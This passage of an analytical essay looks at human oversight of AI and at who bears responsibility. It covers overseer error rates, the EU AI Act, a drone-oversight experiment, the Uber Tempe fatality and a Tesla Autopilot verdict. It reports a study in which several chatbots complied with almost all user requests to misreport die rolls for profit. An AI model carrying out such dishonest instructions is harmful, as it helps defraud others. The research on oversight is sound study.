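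The Parliament Magazine lists cases in which people caught errors: drivers took over from autonomous cars in time, child welfare staff corrected wrong algorithmic advice, and many users spotted false statements by ChatGPT. These people could often see the problem without the machine's help, because a driver sees the road and a social worker knows the family. The same article describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. Walter (2023) cites another online experiment whose participants failed to identify and improve incorrect advice.

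Gaudeul and colleagues discuss research suggesting that people also rely on AI selectively. Police officers in one study tended to follow AI advice when it matched their own professional judgement. In another, only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes relied less on a gender-biased system. This differs from general automation bias or algorithm aversion. An overseer who relies on AI this way will catch errors that surprise her but miss those she would have made herself, so she is a poor safeguard against prejudices she shares with the software.

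In field experiments on recruitment, however, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found that AI could narrow the gender gap in hiring, partly by correcting evaluators' beliefs and partly because more women applied when they expected a fairer process.

### Rare errors and false alarms

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to describe how overseers detect wrong or unfair outputs. Psychologists use this theory to study how people spot a faint signal among distractions. It separates an overseer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from their response bias, which is how readily they call an output wrong. Automation bias makes overseers less likely to call an output wrong, and algorithm aversion makes them more likely to.

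The overseer in the earlier example finds 12 of 20 errors among a thousand rankings, a hit rate of 60%. If she also overrules 5% of the 980 correct rankings, she raises 49 false alarms. If she becomes more cautious about overruling, she may overrule only 1% of the correct rankings, but she will also catch fewer errors, because her ability to tell correct rankings from incorrect ones has not changed.

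The theory predicts how many errors she would catch. It converts each rate into a position on a bell curve and measures sensitivity as the distance between the two positions. A hit rate of 60% lies at 0.25 and a false-alarm rate of 5% at −1.64, so her sensitivity is about 1.9. A false-alarm rate of 1% lies at −2.33. If her sensitivity stays the same, her hit rate lies 1.9 higher, at −0.43, which corresponds to 33%, or about 7 errors out of 20.

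| | Errors caught (hits) | Errors missed | Correct rankings overruled (false alarms) | Wrong results at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Overseer who overrules readily | 12 | 8 | 49 | 57 |
| The same overseer, more cautious | 7 | 13 | 10 | 23 |

In both cases, the overseer increases the number of wrong results. She is fairly good at her job, but there are 49 correct rankings for every wrong one, so even with a low rate of false alarms she introduces more errors than she corrects. When she overrules readily, only about one in five of her interventions is justified.

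Oversight can still be worthwhile in this invented example, because rejecting a qualified applicant may do far more harm than inviting an unqualified one to an interview. The overseer who overrules the AI more readily is worth having if a missed error does more than about four times as much harm as a false alarm. She could also send doubtful cases to a colleague instead of overruling the AI herself. But an employer that counts only the errors she catches would think she had improved the process by 60%, when she might have made it worse.

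Discrimination, like a faulty pattern in credit scores, may show only across many cases, so a single ranking may give no sign of it. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone studies data from days or weeks and has the system redesigned if necessary. Each of the JRC's participants saw twelve pairs, too few to reveal a shift of a few percentage points.

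The distinction between sensitivity and response bias also helps to explain a failure of oversight. If nobody could tell wrong rankings from right ones using the screen provided, the overseer lacked epistemic access, and the provider or the employer should examine the screen. If colleagues with the same screen catch far more errors, she may be too ready to accept the software's rankings. That can be her own fault, or her manager's if the manager complains about every override.

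### Does requiring oversight protect bad systems?

If people often fail at oversight, a law that requires it might make things worse. Ben Green made this argument about public authorities in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which Wilson and colleagues quote at length. He argues that lawmakers assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although no evidence shows that the required oversight improves decisions. The rules still reassure the public, and so "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". They also let an authority avoid accountability when one of its algorithms causes harm.

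By this argument, an oversight rule can be worse than no rule, because an authority without a reviewer would have to defend the algorithm itself. The AI Act is less open to this criticism than the policies Green had in mind, because it requires good data and accuracy as well as oversight. An authority therefore could not legally defend a badly trained system by pointing to its reviewer. It could still do so publicly, however, and Article 14 does rest on the assumption that Green criticizes.

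Wilson and colleagues extend the criticism to companies and researchers. They use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for advertising a "human in the loop" without saying what the person does. They also object to the loop metaphor. In robotics, information travels from sensors to a controller and instructions travel back to the machine, but there is no comparable loop when software helps to reject a job applicant. They suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. Their paper does not measure how common humanwashing is, and they propose surveys and observation of the people who do this work.

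Others accept most of this evidence and conclude that organisations should test oversight. Walter argues that organisations should rely on human overseers only in cases where there is proof that they prevent harm. The Parliament Magazine's article calls for the AI Act to require these tests. Gaudeul and colleagues want organisations to tell overseers when to overrule software, ask them for a reason when they do, and review those decisions for bias. They also recommend auditing the final outcomes, since testing the software alone would miss any bias that people add.

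This is a fair reply to Green, but so far it is mostly a plan, since the JRC did not test any of these measures. Feedback, which the interviewed professionals wanted, is hard to provide because loans take years to repay and nobody learns how rejected applicants would have performed. Testing overseers also addresses Green's objection only if the organisation will stop using the system when they fail. Otherwise, the test is just another form of reassurance.

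### Who answers for errors that everyone expected

Suppose the employer whose trained overseers miss eight errors in twenty changes nothing, and a qualified applicant does not get a job because an overseer misses another error. The overseer could perhaps have caught this one, since she catches most errors like it, but neither she nor her colleagues could have caught them all. If she worked as carefully as a competent person can under those conditions, she does not deserve blame.

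The employee would deserve blame if she had stopped looking at the files. She might also have known that she could no longer keep up and said nothing, though fear for her job would be some excuse. The rate of missed errors does not show which of these happened, so an investigator would have to compare her with colleagues who did the same work.

The people who gave her the task knew the rate of missed errors and could have reduced her workload, improved her screen or stopped using the software. They were responsible for the pattern, even if nobody could have predicted the particular case. They owe the applicant an explanation of why they thought that rate was acceptable, and they deserve blame if they had no good reason.

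In the JRC's experiment, the professionals had causal power because they made each choice themselves, and nothing suggests that making twelve choices exhausted their self-control. They had epistemic access to the kind of risk, since the researchers had told them about the bias, but they did not know how it affected them. Those who said they had relied on the software were no more likely than the others to have followed it. In a real job, a recruiter who knowingly marks a woman down for her gender would be blameworthy. A recruiter who tries to be fair but drifts slightly towards the software's recommendations could hardly notice the drift, but her employer could by comparing her choices with those of others.

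Article 10 of the AI Act would require a provider to examine its data for bias and take measures against it, so a provider could not properly sell software that openly marks women down. Article 14 would have added little, because the participants already had most of the abilities it lists. Article 26 would require an employer to train and support its overseers, but would not explicitly require it to check whether they choose fewer Italians than the applications justify. The Act would also do little about the German participants who had fair software and still preferred Germans. A provider could comply with every requirement and the applicant would still lose the job, and she would have to rely on ordinary discrimination law.

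## The drone experiment: overseers left with one choice

The professionals in the Commission's experiment were free to ignore their software. Other software removes some of the possible actions before people can choose. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects an overseer's sense of responsibility when something goes wrong.

### Ten drones in trouble

The researchers recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274, most of whom had probably never flown a drone. Each participant oversaw a simulated delivery drone on ten 40-second flights, watching its camera feed and readings such as altitude, battery level and wind speed. After 30 seconds a sound signalled an emergency, such as a broken propeller or a tree ahead, and the screen highlighted the relevant readings. Ten seconds later the video disappeared and six actions appeared: fly higher, lower,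 left or right, land immediately, or land at a named place. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

One group could choose any of the six actions. For the other groups, an AI greyed out all but four, two or one, supposedly because the rest were unsafe. The researchers had scripted this AI to be perfect for nine rounds. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, explains that only one action would save the drone each time and that participants could always select it. The wrong options left to the groups with two or four choices were those people had picked most often in a previous study, so they looked plausible. Participants with one option could either take the correct action or let the drone crash.

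The researchers rigged the tenth round so that every participant would have a crash to judge. Every action led to a crash, although some looked sensible. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7, and rated the system and its developer in the same way.

### One option against several

The researchers compared the groups using a test that ranks all the answers and produces a number, H, which is larger the more the groups' ranks differ. With four groups, an H above 7.8 would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. Dividing H by 273, one less than the number of participants, gives a rough estimate of the share of variation in the ranks that is associated with a person's group.

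| Measure | H | Share of variation | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, rounds 1–9 | 128.88 | 47% | More with one option than with two, four or six |
| Own responsibility for the crash | 98.87 | 36% | Lower with one option than with two, four or six |
| Having caused the crash or been able to prevent it | 58.58 | 21% | Lower with one option |
| Having foreseen or understood the crash | 18.56 | 7% | Lower with one option |
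| The system's responsibility | 11.35 | 4% | One option differed from six |
| The developer's responsibility | Not significant | – | None |

Participants with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. Having a choice at all seems to have mattered more than the number of options, although the study had about 70 people per group and could have missed small differences. The abstract reports that ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change either, but the results show the small difference in the table. It is unclear whether the one-option group rated the AI as more responsible or just gave more varied ratings.

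The groups with two, four and six options also made about equally good decisions overall. In a more detailed analysis in the earlier paper, people with six options started out about 15 percentage points less accurate than people with two, but had almost caught up by the ninth round.

### Safer decisions and less responsibility

One reason to put a person in charge of a drone is to have someone responsible if it hurts people. In this experiment, the restriction that clearly improved decisions also made overseers feel that they were not responsible for the crash. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human overseer when the safest design leaves that person nothing to decide.

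The improvement came from an AI that was always right until the last round. Suppose instead that its single option is right 95 times in 100, while people choosing freely among six options save the drone 60 times. Restricting people to that option then prevents up to 35 crashes. In the five cases where the AI is wrong, the overseer can't prevent the crash, because she can only accept the wrong action or let the drone fall. She adds no safety when the AI is right either. In the experiment, participants with one option rejected it 22 times, and each rejection in the first nine rounds crashed a drone that the AI would have saved.

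Responsibility for those five crashes could pass to the provider, because someone still decided which actions to grey out. Yet compared with the other groups, the one-option group felt less responsible and did not hold the developer more responsible. This resembles the responsibility gap that Matthias described, but here the gap exists only in people's opinions, because a real provider could test how often its filter removes the right action.

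The restriction also made the work feel less meaningful. Participants with one option rated it about 0.4 points lower after the tenth round than after the first, while ratings in the other groups stayed level or rose slightly. They had used the system for only about ten minutes, and a real overseer might feel this more strongly after a year or might get used to it. Among participants who had a choice, each extra point of felt autonomy was associated with about five percentage points more correct decisions. Autonomy may have improved their decisions, but people who do well may also feel more in control.

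People who have lost control of a decision sometimes try to get it back. Faas and colleagues cite a case study by Strich and others of loan officers who entered applicants' details into an AI system and passed on its decisions. Some officers began to manipulate the details to change the result. The bank could no longer trust its data, and an applicant could not tell whether the software or the officer had made the decision.

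### Feeling responsible for a crash nobody could prevent

In the final round no participant could have saved the drone.

| | One option | Two, four or six options |
|---|---|---|
| Could the participant save the drone in rounds 1–9? | Yes, by accepting the option | Yes, by finding the right option |
| Could the participant save it in round 10? | No | No |
| Felt responsibility for the crash in round 10 | Lower | Higher |

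Under the three conditions of Sterz and colleagues, none of the 274 participants was responsible for the crash they were judging, because none had causal power over it. Those with several options still felt more responsible than those with one. They had probably learned from nine earlier rounds that one of the actions would work, and assumed they had picked the wrong one.

Faas and colleagues note that people without a choice also felt less knowledgeable and less causally involved, which fits philosophical accounts of responsibility. But all four groups had equally little power over that crash, so the ratings reflected apparent rather than actual control. An employer therefore can't use a survey of how responsible its overseers feel to show that they are responsible.

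The researchers also infer that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, because they rated it as responsible as its developer. Calling a system responsible for a crash does not show this, because people also call faulty brakes responsible for accidents. Wording can influence such judgements. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) describes a study by Petersen and Almor in which people assigned responsibility differently depending on whether they read that "Dr. AI advised" something or that someone used an AI system to advise. The effect was weaker among people with experience of such systems.

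Participants also answered questions about how much they were to blame and how much punishment they deserved, but the 2026 paper does not report their answers. The questionnaire had no questions about the company operating the drone, which would be the deployer. Because the drone was simulated, nobody had to explain a crash to an injured person, and having to do so might change how responsible someone feels.

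### When "reject" is a real choice

Faas and colleagues think that rejecting every action was a pseudo-choice, like Sterz and colleagues' pseudo-options, because it could not save the drone. This may explain why participants seldom did it. The group figures add up to 50 rejections in about 2,740 decisions, though the paper's discussion says 44. In the first nine rounds, however, rejecting the right action changed the outcome by crashing the drone, so it was a real option, though a foolish one. Rejecting made no difference only in the tenth round, which participants could not tell from the others.

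Read literally, Article 14(4)(d) of the AI Act would be satisfied by an interface with only "approve" and "reject", because the overseer could disregard the system's output by pressing "reject". But Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so what happens after she presses the button should matter.

If "reject" leaves the drone to crash, the overseer cannot use it to reduce the risk, and the interface would probably also fail Article 14(4)(e), which concerns stopping the system safely. If "reject" makes the drone hover and then land in an empty field, the same two buttons give her real control. A recruiter who rejects a decision made by software has a real choice if the application then goes to a colleague who reads it, but not if the software returns the same decision. A useful test is whether rejecting a wrong decision leads to a better result than letting it stand. The overseer also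 needs enough time to see that the system is wrong, and seven seconds may not be enough.

A provider could reply that the five abilities in Article 14(4) apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and that a simple interface suits an emergency. No court has yet decided how much choice is enough. Article 14 also applies to drones less directly than Faas and colleagues suggest when they describe autonomous drones as high-risk systems. For products under EU aviation law, the Act only requires the Commission to take Article 14 into account when writing aviation rules.

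Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, so one extra option might be enough to make an overseer accept responsibility. A designer might therefore be tempted to add a token option, but if it is obviously absurd, the overseer still has only one action she could reasonably take. Faas and colleagues warn against this and think that oversight based on pseudo-choices should not satisfy the Act.

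### How automation changes the sense of agency

In psychology, the sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (2021) links it to feelings of responsibility and regret. Losing this sense may also help explain why operators struggle to take over when an automated system fails.

Researchers can ask people how much control they feel, or they can measure intentional binding, which is the tendency to judge the time between an action and its effect as shorter when the action was voluntary. A longer estimate is therefore a sign, though a disputed one, that the person feels less in control.

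Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures with 13 people who supervised a simulated aircraft and steered it away from others. At the lowest level of automation, participants chose a new heading, dialled it in and pressed a button to engage it. At the second level the system chose the heading, at the third it also dialled it in, and at the fourth it did everything. Participants reported less control with each increase in automation, and their time estimates grew longer, although the final button press was the same at the first three levels. So a person who only confirms a machine's choice may feel less control than one who made the choice, even if nothing happens without her approval. The sample was small, and none of the participants had particular expertise in flying.

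In simpler experiments, people's feeling of control has grown gradually with the number of options. In *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding* (Barlas and Kopp, 2018), 22 people pressed a key from a set of one, two, three or four, and an arrow then appeared. Their average rating of control over the arrow, on a scale from 1 to 6, rose from 3.32 with one key to 3.50 with two, 3.70 with three and 3.87 with four. The extra keys gave them no more actual control, because the arrow matched the key only half the time, at random. *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency* (Barlas and Obhi, 2013) compared one, three and seven buttons and found stronger overall binding with seven than with one, but no significant difference between three and either of the others.

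The drone study instead found a jump between one option and two. This may be because participants in the key-press studies experienced every number of options and could compare them, while each drone overseer experienced only one number of options.

The two measures can also give conflicting results. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), military cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack. The cadets reported less responsibility when they worked with an AI, but the indirect measure showed a stronger sense of agency in morally difficult situations. An investigator can't use either measure to determine whether a particular operator was responsible.

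### Cheating through a machine

The drone study took choices away from people, but people can also distance themselves from a choice by giving it to a machine. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2022 review, cites an experiment that found people had a weaker sense of agency when they ordered others to act than when they acted themselves.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such distance makes people cheat more. In the first study, 597 participants saw ten die rolls and received one US cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others instructed a simple program to report them.

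| How participants reported the rolls | How they could cheat | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Enter a false number | About 95% |
| By writing rules for the program | State which false number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing training examples | Pick examples with inflated reports | About 50% |
| By setting a goal on a dial | Turn it from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

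In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. The 15% figure overstates how many people wanted outright fraud, because the researchers counted any setting other than full accuracy as at least partial cheating. But the comparison supports the researchers' explanation that people want to avoid seeing themselves as dishonest, which is easier if they never have to spell out the lie.

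A third study compared software with human helpers. Of the 390 people who wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some dishonesty, and there was no evidence that they asked more of it from machines. About half of the human helpers refused requests for full cheating, even though refusing lost them money. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

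In a fourth study, where cheating meant hiding income from a tax that went to the Red Cross, the models complied less often, about 60% of the time. The most effective safeguard tested was an explicit ban added to the end of each user's instructions. These models are now old, so current ones may behave differently. The dial results do not depend on these models, because the program behind the dial only adjusted the numbers to reach a chosen total.

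A person who turns the dial to "maximize profit" has causal power and acts freely. She might argue that she never told the program to lie. Köbis and colleagues' check of the training examples counts against a similar excuse, because most people in a separate group correctly predicted how the program would behave. Like the maker of Matthias's lift, she could foresee the kind of behaviour, though not each report. An employer that tells its ranking software to maximise profit and asks nothing further is in a similar position if the software then marks down parents.

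Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so they did not show that the dial made people feel less responsible. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* offers some indirect support for this idea. When people divided money, those who involved an AI gave the other person less, and those who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it.

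### Which conditions the drone overseers met

Every drone overseer had causal power in the first nine rounds, though those with one option could save the drone only by agreeing with the AI. In the tenth round, no overseer had causal power. Their epistemic access was limited because the researchers had not told them how much wind was dangerous. They could see the readings and give sensible reasons for their decisions, but those who had a choice often picked the wrong action. Their written answers showed that they stayed engaged, so nothing suggests that their self-control failed. However, the experiment consisted of ten emergencies in a row, so it did not test whether overseers could stay alert through a quiet shift.

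With a real drone, the provider would decide which actions to remove and could measure how often its filter removed the right one. People at the provider would therefore meet the conditions for responsibility when the filter caused a crash. A deployer that knew its overseers could only approve would share that responsibility.

Where Article 14 applies directly, it would require the provider to give overseers a way to disregard the AI's option and stop the system safely. It sets no minimum number of options or amount of time to choose between them. If the provider had built in a safe landing that worked in the tenth round, an overseer with good reason to doubt the AI's option could have saved the drone. If she had ignored that reason, she could have been responsible for a crash.

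## The Uber crash in Tempe and the responsibility of drivers

Unlike the overseers in the drone experiment, who faced ten emergencies in a row, Rafaela Vasquez sat alone at the wheel of a self-driving test car, on a route she knew well, in case it made a mistake. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to Newsday (2023), it was the first fatal collision involving a fully autonomous car.

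The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software. The software did all the driving on a mapped loop through the city, while Vasquez had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She was the overseer, and Uber was in effect both provider and deployer, because it had developed the system and was using it.

### What the car detected

The most detailed account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and it does not assign legal blame.

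| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. The car is travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object and assumes that she is stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
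| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object again, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second pause in braking begins |
| 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The pause ends. An alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel. The car is travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

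The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software failed to predict where she was going. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Every time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It therefore treated one person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of which seemed to be standing still or travelling along the next lane.

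### Why the car did not brake

Uber's engineers worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist, so they programmed the software to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. They defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software did not alert the driver when the pause began. After the pause it braked hard only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed down gently, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

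When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. If it had immediately braked as hard as the road surface allowed, it would have stopped in an estimated 21 metres. If it had immediately braked at the software's own maximum, it would have hit her at about 17 mph instead of 39. Removing the pause alone would have helped much less, because the limit on how fast braking could build up meant the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph.

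The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. With its system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably.

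The driver was therefore the main protection in situations the software could not handle, and the first alarm left her a fifth of a second to react.

### What the driver was doing

An inward-facing camera recorded Vasquez throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that, while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

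Records from a video service showed that Vasquez's account was streaming a television show from 9:16 p.m. until 9:59 p.m., a minute after the crash. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no input from her at that time. Her lawyers later said instead that she had been reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

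On either account she was not watching the road, but the difference matters because an employer that sends messages to a lone driver shares the blame if she reads them. The camera did not show the phone, and there was no trial to settle which account is right.

The investigators found that the street lighting was good enough for Vasquez to see Herzberg and that nothing blocked her view. They estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. By the time Vasquez looked up, it was too late to stop.

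### What the company had left undone

Uber originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017, about five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to one person. It said a new tablet had made recording easier and the change allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB pointed out that the second person had also helped watch the road and reminded drivers of their duties.

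Uber prohibited phone use in its cars and could dismiss drivers for it, but supervisors rarely reviewed the camera recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 drivers using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

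Uber had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its drivers to expect pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and drivers said they met such pedestrians routinely. So people at the company knew about a hazard that its software was not designed to account for.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective supervision of drivers, and too little protection against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement, and Arizona's weak supervision of vehicle testing.

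### A conviction for the driver and no charge for the company

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash and closed its Arizona testing programme, according to Fortune (2019). The prosecutor's office for the county that includes Tempe had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the prosecutor in a neighbouring county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons. She returned the case to the first office and recommended that an expert work out what the driver would or should have seen.

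The law professor Bryant Walker Smith said the letter "doesn't exonerate Uber", according to Stanford CIS's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car*. The company could still have been at fault even if it committed no crime.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, Shepardson of Reuters reported. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to Newsday's report of the hearing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had one job, to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, such a crash was "not a question of if but when".

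### Moral crumple zones

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that human operators can protect technology in a similar way. When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it may take the moral and legal blame even though she had little control, and this protects the system's reputation.

One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The instruments led operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. No instrument directly showed the water level in the core. Early news reports blamed human error. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up when he should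 have lowered it. A stall warning sounded a few seconds later, but it stopped once the stall became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading. It sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the stall.

Elish does not think every machine accident produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians had no way to know about the error, inquiries took months, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. She concludes that crumple zones tend to form soon after a highly publicised accident. In her examples of crumple zones, the operators also seemed able to intervene, and the automation had worked as its designers intended.

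The Tempe crash fits this pattern. Within days, the city's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. The software also held back the brakes as designed.

But Elish defines a moral crumple zone as a case where people misattribute responsibility to someone with limited control, and that part of the definition fits the Tempe crash badly. The Air France pilots were trying to save their aircraft, whereas Vasquez was not looking at the road. Her brake pedal and steering wheel worked, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to use them. Elish wrote before the final accident report, when others had only raised the concern that Vasquez had been watching a show. Calling Vasquez merely a scapegoat means ignoring most of what the camera recorded.

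Elish's term "moral crumple zone" still describes what happened to everyone else's responsibility. If, as Kiener holds, responsibility is not divided like a pie, Vasquez's fault did not reduce the fault of the managers who removed the second employee and left the recordings unwatched. Yet only Vasquez was convicted, so a person can deserve blame and still shield others from it. Elish's definition does not quite cover this case, because the blame was misplaced only in that it stopped with Vasquez. Polk gave no reasons for not charging Uber, so we don't know whether Vasquez's conduct influenced that decision.

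### Does boredom remove self-control?

Sterz and colleagues' example of a person who monitors an uneventful fleet of vehicles suggests that Vasquez may have lacked self-control, since willpower cannot keep someone fully attentive to an empty road night after night. The NTSB's review of research on people who monitor automated systems gives this some support. It found that they are consistently very poor at noticing failures and get worse as the system becomes more reliable. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode.

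However, Vasquez did more than let her mind wander. The show had been streaming for about three minutes when she entered the public road. About 15 minutes before the drive, she had taken a phone out of her backpack and put it at the bottom of the console. The investigators ruled out fatigue and intoxication. If the show was on the phone she was looking at, she made the crucial choice while the car was still parked, before the boredom of that shift began.

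People take something to watch when they expect to be bored, and 73 uneventful trips may have taught her to expect boredom. That would explain her choice, but it would not show that she was unable to choose differently. If she could foresee the boredom, she also had a reason to leave her phone in her bag. Similarly, drivers who know that wine makes them sleepy are responsible for driving after drinking it, even if they cannot help falling asleep on the way home.

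Boredom would be a better excuse for using a phone at the wheel if almost no driver could resist it. If nine out of ten lone drivers were using their phones after three months, Uber would have been asking for something ordinary people could not do, whereas the individual would be more at fault if only one in ten were. Uber had recordings that could have shown how common phone use was, but did not study them. The 18 drivers it caught are a minimum, because it seldom checked.

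On the evidence available, foreseeable boredom explains why Vasquez lost her concentration and makes her somewhat less blameworthy, but it did not remove her self-control. Boredom would be a much stronger excuse for a driver who had kept her eyes on the road, stared blankly at Herzberg and reacted too late. Uber's responsibility does not depend on Vasquez's use of her phone, because a bored driver who was watching the road might well have reacted too late. Uber relied on human attention as its last defence but did little to check that its drivers were paying attention.

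After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car, limited time at the wheel to four hours per shift, and installed a camera that sends an alert when a driver looks away for several seconds. These measures support self-control better than a written rule does, though the NTSB thought they only began to solve the problem.

### A jury that divided the fault

In a criminal case each defendant is either guilty or not guilty, but an American civil jury can divide fault by percentage. A Miami jury did this in August 2025, in a case about another driver distracted by a phone.

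On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked vehicle, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the parked vehicle. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was injured.

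The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, the driver, 67%. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, and Tesla's share came to $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla therefore owes about $243 million, although the jury found the driver about twice as responsible for the crash.

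Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Business groups supported Tesla, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also supported Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit would be about $128 million and the total award about $170 million. If it counted the full $129 million, the limit would be $387 million and the award would not change.

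In September, the victims' side argued that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car had led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla again asked the court to vacate the verdict and blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The court did not appear to have ruled by early December.

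The jury's percentages divide the damages and do not measure blameworthiness. They do show that a court can still examine the company's role when the driver was obviously careless. The victims' argument concerns McGee's epistemic access, because a driver who overestimates a system cannot judge when it is safe to look away. Tesla's messages were mixed. Elish quotes its chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying in 2015 that the technology was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off", while also telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

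Vasquez could not make that argument as easily. Uber had spent three weeks training her, including on the system's limitations, and was paying her to expect mistakes.

### Britain's immunity for the "user-in-charge"

Courts decide such cases after someone has been hurt, whereas Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance when a person in the driving seat stops being responsible for the driving.

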